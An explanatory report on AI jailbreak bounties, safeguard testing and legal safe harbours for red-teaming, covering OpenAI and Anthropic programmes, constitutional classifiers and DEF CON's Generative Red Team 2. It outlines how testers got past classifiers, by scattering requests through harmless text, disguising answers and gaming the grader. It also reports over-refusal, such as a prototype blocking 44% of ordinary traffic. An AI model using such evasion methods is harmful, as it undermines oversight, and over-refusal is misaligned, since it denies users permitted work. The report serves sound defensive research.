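For the passport flaw, OpenAI would pay up to $7,500. Microsoft would pay up to $8,000 if it rated the prompt injection critical, or up to $12,000 if it also treated the leak as information disclosure. If the attack worked 20% of the time, the finder could still expect a payment from Microsoft, whose Copilot rules require a flaw to be reproducible but set no percentage. Microsoft does consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the lower success rate might reduce the rating. To meet OpenAI's reliability requirement, the finder could try to make the attack more reliable before reporting it, so the requirement encourages people to improve attacks and delay telling the developer.

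OpenAI's exception requires a direct path to "user harm", but in the image jailbreak, the person in the images may never have used the product. OpenAI would probably not read the phrase so literally in a case this serious, though changing it to "harm to people" would remove the ambiguity.

The job-advice report has better evidence than most reports of bias, but neither company is likely to pay a bounty for it. OpenAI could ask for a discrete fix, and the finder might have none to suggest except retraining. Microsoft lists fairness as a category it investigates, so the finder is more likely to reach the right staff there, though still without payment.

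The dosage error is the best candidate for OpenAI's exception because an overdose directly harms the user and the finder can propose a discrete remedy, such as displaying the leaflet's own dosage line. A report that only complained of wrong doses, without proposing a remedy, would look like a report of an ordinary hallucination. Microsoft's nearest category, information integrity, covers false content created with intent to deceive, and this error was unintentional. The finder would have to submit it as AI-derived harm, and its acceptance would depend on whether the triage staff recognized the danger.

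## Running a bounty for model behaviour

Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks, partly because no one knows how many exist or when two of them are the same. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in their private bounties by using a fixed list of forbidden questions. The company writes the list and selects the participants, who look for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that makes the model answer every question on the list. A grader marks the answers and the company pays according to the score, so it doesn't have to debate whether each bad output deserves a reward.

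Setting the pass mark is the hard part, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then give a vague or wrong answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic handled this. Suppose a question asked how to bake sourdough bread. Anthropic would ask a version of the model without safety training and list the details that kept appearing in its answers, such as the ratio of flour to water, the rising time and the oven temperature. A language model would then give a participant's answer one point for each listed detail it contained. If the version without safety training averaged eight points, an answer with four points would pass.

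### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks in biology since 2025. The table compares the terms of its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and the standing programme it announced on 9 July 2026.

| | GPT-5 round | GPT-5.5 round | Standing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing period | From 16 September 2025 | Until 27 July 2026 | No end date |
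| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | GPT-5.6, then later models |
| Questions | Ten, on biology and chemistry | Five, on biology | Number not announced |
| Prize for one prompt that answers them all | $25,000, to the first finder | $25,000, to the first finder; raised to $50,000 in July | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000, to the first team | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |

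In the GPT-5.5 round, the prompt had to work in a new conversation with no earlier messages, without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI invited people it already trusted to test biological safeguards and reviewed applications from others. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The number of questions affects how hard the prize is to win. Suppose a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others. It would get answers to all ten questions about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and to all five on a shorter list about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Halving the list would roughly triple the prompt's chance of winning, unless the remaining questions were harder.

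An attacker could also get the same information without a prompt that meets these terms, either by using a different jailbreak for each of the five questions or by persisting through a long conversation until the model answers. The GPT-5 round had a fixed prize for the first method, but in the later rounds OpenAI offers only a discretionary award for partial success.

In a short round, a researcher who finds a jailbreak a week after the deadline can't claim a prize, so they have less reason to report it. Making the programme permanent fixes this. It takes applications continuously and will move to new models as OpenAI releases them.

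### Anthropic's first large test

By August 2024, Anthropic was already running an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. That month, it announced a new bounty in *Model safety bug bounty*, paying up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet deployed. Testing a safeguard before release lets the developer redesign it without leaving customers exposed in the meantime.

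The safeguard was a set of what Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block anything forbidden by a written list of rules. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Anthropic gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

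Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the bounty, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but nine contained answers to more than six at that standard. No report contained more than five answers with full detail. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 per hour of work, mostly for partial successes.

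The prototype did well in the bounty, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. A bounty result means little without the refusal rate, since nobody could win a bounty against a safeguard that refused everything.

Many of the highest-scoring reports also exploited the grader more than they defeated the safeguard. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and the answer still matched enough of the listed details to score. Others got the model to write very long answers, which gained points through length alone. In the sourdough example, a rambling essay about bread in general might mention four of the eight details without explaining how to bake a loaf.

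One report looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the output as harmful, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic might have missed the error if it had tested the classifier alone.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, describes a later week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

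Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had answers to every question but no single method that qualified. It paid the four a total of $55,000. It estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the payout was about $15 per hour of effort. The 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so presumably more tried.

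According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Extending a method that had worked on seven questions to the eighth took at least three more hours. These figures are useful estimates of how long a skilled attacker would need to break the safeguards. They are probably too low, because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory.

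Anthropic also argues in the safeguards report that jailbroken answers were much less detailed than an unguarded model's. The report's table supports this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, with 4.8 points against 4.4. The pass mark ranged from 42% of the unguarded model's average on one question to 91% on another. Participants also moved on as soon as they passed, so their scores don't measure how much detail they could have extracted.

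The grader also made mistakes in the other direction. It was itself a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic reran the grading and found that 0.26% of all results would have changed. The error was small, but a participant who had broken the system and got a refusal from the grader might have concluded that the attack had failed.

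### How the breaks changed Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic continued with invited participants, offering up to $25,000 for breaking an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That round ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later the participants moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. By March 2026, Anthropic was running the bounty continuously and paying up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers, and accepts only answers to its biology questions.

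*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how later testers broke the system and how Anthropic redesigned it. In the older design, one classifier read the user's input and another read only the model's output. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier didn't flag it. Both attacks worked because neither classifier compared the input with the output.

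Anthropic therefore switched to a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which cost 50% more to run. To save money, the next version used a cheap classifier to screen everything and passed only suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The final version added a check on the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

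The table combines figures from Cunningham and colleagues with counts for the final system from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A break is high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk breaks | High-risk breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
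| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Four of the 13 breaks of the older system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own count. One break of the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and the payment rules along the way.

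Anthropic used the 13 breaks to find a design weakness that many of them exploited, rather than training the old classifiers to recognise each one. The best argument for paying for jailbreaks, even if the supply is endless, is that a handful can expose a common cause.

Even a successful attack can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that someone could devise an attack that does less damage to the model's abilities.

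### Generative Red Team 2

The other way to run a bounty is to let participants decide what to look for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Red Team 2, a two-day event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in August 2024. This was the trial of coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell and colleagues had arranged. Participants targeted OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and answers.

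Participants had to show that the system violated its model card, in which the organisers had deliberately made claims too ambitious to be true. A panel judged whether each reported flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. The panel consisted of staff from OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute, and its partner on OLMo's safety programme, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the panel made the final decision. Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel for disputes, but the event didn't have one.

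The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single failure rather than a pattern. Security researchers are used to proving a flaw by making it happen once, but the panel wanted statistical evidence.

To keep people interested, the panel introduced two levels of payment during the first day: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each. By the end of the day, the panel was paying only for evidence of a more general failure. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later change, but he kept going, learned to produce systematic evidence, and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given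 up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping small rewards but limiting how many each person can collect.

A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice. The model gave advice that sometimes included invented information, and its model card could be read as approving this use. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. This response was quick and honest, but it didn't change the model's behaviour. It helps a company deciding whether to build a legal service on OLMo more than it helps a tenant who has never heard of model cards.

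The organisers learned several practical things about judging such reports:

- The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures and hide the successes. Some still made claims that their own data contradicted.
- WildGuard had a looser setting than the panel expected. When it caught a harmful request, it asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, where a fixed refusal would have been safer. Many reports were really about this connection, which the participants couldn't see.
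- Some reports called for knowledge of law or chemistry. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.
- Participants had no good way to label answers as safe or unsafe. The organisers think that adding one would improve the evidence more than any other change to the software.

Most of the people who wrote the paper worked for the organisations that ran the event, and the paper doesn't compare it with another way of running one. But the legal-advice report described a flaw that OpenAI's and Anthropic's exams could not have uncovered, because their questions are about weapons. The drawback of this kind of event is that people have to read and argue about every report, which was already hard with 200.

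### Open and invite-only programmes

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on these programmes that considers how far methods from software security can help when people get around a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies broadly welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties and thought they could help in much the same way as vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software.

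The agencies distinguish "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes" and suggest principles for running both. Professional Security reports that the agencies drew partly on the institute's experience judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents. The post favours neither fully open nor fully closed programmes. Open ones attract more varied submissions, while invitation-only ones make the risks easier to manage. It suggests that a hybrid, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access, might combine the advantages of both.

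Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, adds that many researchers learn their skills in public programmes, so a field that relies on invitation-only programmes may run short of skilled people to invite. His point is sensible, though he is an executive at Intigriti, which sells bounty programmes. The security engineer at DEF CON, for example, improved because the event let him in before he could write a good report.

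The public broke one Anthropic system in a week, while invited testers had failed to break an earlier one in two months. This is weak evidence for open challenges, because the two groups also had different questions and the earlier system refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The open challenge attracted far more people, and Anthropic has reported no harm from it, even though its questions were about chemical weapons. A company could reasonably use an open challenge with safer questions to find good testers, then invite them to work on the dangerous ones.

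### What confidentiality costs

Some secrecy is reasonable in a bounty about biological weapons. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and publishing the test questions would reveal which information the company most wants to protect. But the agreements cover much more than jailbreaks and test questions.

Anthropic lets participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part. They need its permission to reveal their own jailbreaks, the questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely store and publish whatever they submit.

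Terms like these make the company the only source of information about its own test. Anthropic awards money by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how it decides whether an answer passes. If a participant thinks the grader wrongly rejected a jailbreak, no outsider can check. Academics who need publications may decide the work isn't worth signing a non-disclosure agreement, and then the bounty loses some of the people best able to win it.

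Much of this secrecy does little for safety. A developer could publish the number of participants, their hours, the pass mark, the best score and the number of successful breaks without helping an attacker. Anthropic has released most of these figures for several of its tests. OpenAI gave none of them in its announcements of the three biology bounties. When it launched the GPT-5.5 round and the standing programme, it didn't say whether anyone had won the preceding round.

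### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed bounty prize can wrongly suggest that a system has withstood attack. No participant in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage classifier found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

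The final system has a better record, but that record rests on a single high-risk break in 198,000 queries. If breaks turn up at random, a system no stronger than the two-stage classifier would produce one or none in that many queries about 48% of the time. Even the original system, with its much higher rate, would do so about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one good idea can lead to several breaks and so queries aren't independent. The final system may well be the strongest, and there are technical reasons to expect it, but the bounty alone doesn't establish that.

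A bounty's result also depends on how it defines winning. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field. The one high-risk break of the final system got answers to at least six of eight questions, though only to the half-detail standard. They still report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because for that claim they count only attacks that get highly detailed answers to all eight. Both standards are defensible, but someone trying to build a weapon could get a lot of help from six answers out of eight.

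A prize may also go unclaimed because it is too small. Anthropic calculates that a top payment of $26,000 for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour, but only people who succeed earn that rate. Someone who expects 50 hours of work and a one-in-ten chance of winning $35,000 can expect only $70 an hour, and may prefer an ordinary security bounty with better odds. Anthropic says it watches for black-market sales of jailbreaks and for falling participation, either of which could lead it to raise the payments. This is a sensible check, though sales between careful buyers and sellers may go undetected.

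If the developer publishes the effort involved, an unclaimed prize still shows that a known number of people, working for a known number of hours under stated rules, didn't succeed. A casual attacker with less skill and no grader would probably fail too. The result is much weaker evidence that a well-funded group with automated tools would fail, and it is no evidence about harms that the questions don't cover. For example, a model could withstand every biology bounty and still recommend ten times the safe dose of a painkiller to Portuguese customers.

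Without those figures, outsiders can conclude very little. For example, OpenAI may have doubled its biology prize to attract stronger competitors after nobody won, or to find the next jailbreak sooner after somebody did.

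## Getting legal permission to test and report

Participants in a private bounty have the company's permission to attack its model. Researchers outside the bounty often lack that permission, because many developers' terms of service forbid the prompts that a safety test needs. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, but the developer could also sue, and some tests can break criminal law even if the developer approves of them.

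### What a researcher risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of seven developers. It found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking and bypassing safety guardrails. Companies write these terms to deter abuse, but the terms also apply to researchers who have a good reason to break them, and the developer can close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal.

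The researchers knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen repeatedly lost access to Midjourney without warning after investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Companies may also block a suspended user's credit card and e-mail address, which can make it difficult to open a new account. The unrefunded fees can reach hundreds of dollars.

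It is hard to tell how common this is. The paper withholds most of the cases to protect the people involved, and its account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with the work. They described colleagues choosing milder subjects, such as text rather than images, and sharing findings only with close contacts. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of such research, said that real examples of deterred research would help make the case.

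A developer in the United States could sue under two main laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows civil suits against people who circumvent technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. Applying the CFAA to attacks on models is complicated, but developers have already made similar accusations. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI sought to have a lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

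Both laws also have criminal provisions. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The policy defines good faith as testing for or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include measuring whether a chatbot gives worse job advice to applicants with foreign-sounding names.

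A safe harbour, or promise not to punish good-faith testers, removes only some of these risks.

| Risk | Who could act | What a developer's safe harbour can do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | The developer | Prevent it, if the developer promises to leave researchers' accounts open |
| Claim for breach of terms | The developer | Waive the terms that forbid the test |
| Civil computer-misuse claim | The developer, or another company whose system the test reaches | Authorise access to the developer's own systems |
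| Civil anti-circumvention claim | The developer or another rights holder | Rule out a claim by the developer |
| Criminal charge for hacking | Prosecutors | Help show that the researcher had authorisation |
| Criminal charge over illegal material | Prosecutors | Nothing |

### Material that is illegal to create or keep

The last row matters most for child sexual abuse material, whether real or generated by a model. Some offences involving it carry strict liability, which means a court can convict someone who had no bad intention. Longpre and colleagues warn in the FLARE-AI paper that possessing evidence of a flaw involving this material, or submitting it in a report, may be a crime. They consider image and video generators particularly prone to such flaws.

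This makes it dangerous to keep every output, as the finder did in the sample report on the pharmacy chatbot. A researcher who ran a similar automated test on an image generator could save illegal files overnight without looking at any of them.

Reporting systems offer little help with this material. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on it. Google sends researchers to the process the public uses to report illegal content, and FLARE-AI uses a screening question to direct them to specialised authorities. A developer's permission doesn't solve the problem, because a company can't waive criminal law. The 2024 safe harbour paper therefore recommends that governments issue clear rules for testing models that might produce illegal content, and protect responsible testers by statute where appropriate.

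Outside researchers should never prompt a model for this material unless the law where they work clearly authorises it. Someone who suspects that an image generator would produce it can report the suspicion in words without trying to confirm it. If such an image appears unexpectedly, the researcher should stop the test and not copy, screenshot or forward anything, even to the developer. A lawyer and a national hotline, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, can advise on what to do about files already on the computer.

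### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Some developers already offered safe harbours for security research in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found two weaknesses in them. The safe harbours covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but mostly left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so either company could withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it.

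The paper asks developers to make two commitments, both covering research into any behaviour that their usage policies prohibit. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The developer would also treat their access as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim against them and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The developer would not have the final say on what counts as good faith.

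The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer independent review of applications for access, and run a transparent appeals process that restores wrongly suspended accounts. A promise not to sue would have done little to help Southen, because he needed his account back.

In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting services or looking for other people's data. A researcher who came across such data would have to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

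Even if a developer accepted all of this, its promises would bind only itself. Suppose a researcher tests Developer A's model through a pharmacy's website. Developer A's safe harbour does not stop the pharmacy from claiming that the researcher misused its site, or a customer from complaining that the test exposed a prescription. GitHub, a software hosting company, partly addresses this in its bounty terms. It shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after that party has promised not to sue the researcher, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission.

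The proposal attracted wide support but changed few policies. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found no major developer that comprehensively protected outside evaluators.

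### The 2024 copyright ruling

Researchers also asked the US government to remove one of the legal threats. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt activities from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, supporters sought an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Department of Justice and members of Congress also called for legal protection.

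The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. Perlmutter reasoned that the problems the supporters described came from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption could block a DMCA claim, but it couldn't make a company reopen an account. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes her conclusion that an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". The Office's Suzy Wilson said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

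Her reasoning gave researchers part of what they wanted. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that, in the Office's view, don't violate section 1201 on their own:

- using prompt injections or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- bypassing rate limits, which restrict how quickly a user can send requests

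A researcher who receives a legal threat under section 1201 can now cite the Office's view, although a court could disagree. But the ruling provides no defence under other laws. Opening a new account after a ban may still breach the developer's terms, and the developer could cite it under the CFAA as evidence that the researcher knew the access was unauthorised. Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has no security purpose. Researchers with a security purpose have an older exemption, which the Librarian renewed in the same round (Federal Register, 2024).

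The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices. If the Librarian agrees, the security exemption will last until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026.

### Whose permission covers model behaviour in 2026

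In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that do promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties pursue them over authorised work.

The framework in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses. HackerOne also addresses the 2024 complaint about Meta and Anthropic by saying that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw its protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to accepted research practice, but it does not name an independent judge.

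At launch, the framework did not include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open, so it is closer to a legal safe harbour than a technical one. It applies only to systems the company owns or controls. It also doesn't change what a bounty covers, so a company could protect a researcher who reports a jailbreak and still pay nothing. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that alone doesn't mean it has adopted the AI version. Researchers can check for the badge on the programme's page.

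Developers' own policies are less clear about model behaviour. OpenAI's 2024 extension explicitly includes safety research, but Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was ambiguous. The word "academic", for example, might exclude an artist or someone working for a security company.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quoted it in early 2026, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability. Under the policy, researchers should do only what is "minimally required" to prove the vulnerability exists. That limit suits a leaky web server, where one malformed request may be enough. It is harder to apply to the dosage error, which took 400 trials to measure, though the finder could reasonably argue that proving an error rate requires that many. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

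Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and its terms were among those that restricted such testing in 2024. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that Google's permission to look for security flaws also covers testing what Gemini writes. Gemini's feedback button lets users report bad answers, but it doesn't clearly give them permission to provoke hundreds of them.

### Bad actors who pose as researchers

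Developers have good reason to limit these promises, because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what people do, not on who they say they are. Someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to hurt people has broken the rules and loses the protection. The developer or a court can establish afterwards that the rules were broken, so malicious users still face the same legal threat.

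This argument is convincing for lawsuits, since the threat of being sued for breaking the terms of service probably wouldn't deter a person trying to build a weapon. It is less convincing for account suspensions because a suspension, unlike a lawsuit, can interrupt a dangerous conversation before the harm occurs. If a company stopped monitoring everyone who claimed to be a researcher, an impostor could get the answers before anyone checked the claim.

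Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest two ways round it. In one, universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them access keys that the developer can trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. However, a developer might accept only a few partners, which would exclude researchers without an institution.

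The other approach keeps normal monitoring in place and lets researchers appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer. The developer doesn't have to trust anyone in advance, but the researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting. Appeals seem sufficient for most research, such as tests for bias or wrong medical advice. Advance vetting makes more sense for research on biological weapons and advanced hacking, where a single impostor could do great damage.

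Developers' existing programmes for vetted testers don't replace independent access. OpenAI chooses the outside testers in its network and commissions their work, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues they had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into its programmes. Other applicants may never hear back.

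### Legal duties to accept reports

A duty to accept reports is separate from permission to test, and most rules that mention such a duty are voluntary or cover only security. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in late 2025, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for deployed AI systems. Woolslayer explains in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that it requires organisations that develop or operate these systems to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy. It also requires developers to provide patches where possible, notify the companies that run their systems, and plan for models they cannot easily update.

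The standard is not a legal requirement, though Woolslayer, who works for HackerOne, expects it to influence regulators, auditors and buyers. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for security reports. A company that followed the standard would have to open one, but it could still turn away a report of biased job advice.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law. From December 2027, the version adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. It mostly excludes services that run only on the provider's servers, so it more clearly covers an assistant that customers install than a chatbot they visit on a website. It too is limited to cybersecurity.

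The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers a wider range of dangers but is voluntary. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which concerns only the most capable models, gives reporting channels and bug bounties as examples of how to monitor a model after release, so signatories can choose other methods.

In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal arguing that few of them had kept the promise. Some paid for reports of security flaws, the Federation wrote, but few offered concrete protection for safety research.

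### A checklist before testing starts

1. **List every company the test will touch.** Include the model's developer and any business whose website or data the test will use. Each one needs to give its own permission.
2. **Save dated copies of the rules.** These include the terms of service, usage policy, disclosure policy, bounty scope and safe harbour. Companies change them, and the researcher may later need to show which version applied.
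3. **Find the words that permit this particular test.** Permission to look for security vulnerabilities may not cover jailbreaks, bias or wrong advice. If the wording is unclear, ask the company in writing and keep the answer.
4. **Read the conditions.** Check who decides what counts as good faith, whether the promise protects accounts, and when the researcher may publish. Watch for a non-disclosure agreement.
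5. **Check the criminal law in the countries involved.** A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. Anyone planning to test for content that may be illegal should speak to a lawyer first, and automated image tests need a plan that prevents the computer from saving illegal files.
6. **Limit the test.** Use accounts and personal data created for the purpose, set a maximum number of queries, and decide in advance what result would be enough to stop. If the model can be downloaded, testing a private copy avoids the risk to an account, though its licence still applies.
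7. **Keep a record of the purpose and method.** A short plan written beforehand and a log of what happened make good faith easier to prove. Leave out any material that is illegal to possess.
8. **Prepare for a suspension.** Don't run the test from an account that other work depends on, and find the appeals process beforehand. If the company closes the account, appeal before opening another. Some finders, including Transluce, may give no notice to developers that retaliate, but a researcher without a lawyer should get advice before doing the same.

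## Repairing a reported flaw and testing the repair

After accepting a report, a developer usually starts by changing something around the model, such as a filter, and leaves retraining for later. Any repair can stop the reported prompt while close variants still work, or block harmless requests along with harmful ones. The developer and the finder therefore need to agree on what result would count as fixed, and then retest.

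### What a developer can change

The table starts with the shallowest change. The times are rough and assume that the developer hosts the model.

| Change | Time to take effect | Side effects | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the reported text | Minutes to hours | Few if the match is exact; a broad pattern catches harmless messages | The same request works in other words |
| Update an input or output filter | A day to a few weeks | More refusals of harmless requests | Disguised requests get through, or complaints about refusals rise |
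| Alter the system prompt | Hours | Can affect every conversation | The flaw gets rarer but persists, or survives in products with a different prompt |
| Restrict a tool or API | A day to about three months | Users lose a feature or have to approve more actions | The same harm occurs through another tool or interface |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Unrelated behaviour changes | The flaw returns in a new form or a later version |
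| Withdraw the product | Hours | Everyone loses the product | People still reach the model through another service or a downloaded copy |

Blocking the reported text is worth doing on the first day, but the block rarely stays effective for long. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote text patterns that matched known jailbreaks. Patterns written from one example of each kind of jailbreak cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 15-fold but were much less effective against variants.

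Engineers can update a filter without changing the main model. In 2026, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new filter that blocks a reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Such side effects can be reduced later. When the same model's biology filter blocked too many harmless requests, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to spell out the harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained it. It then checked that the filter still caught harmful requests.

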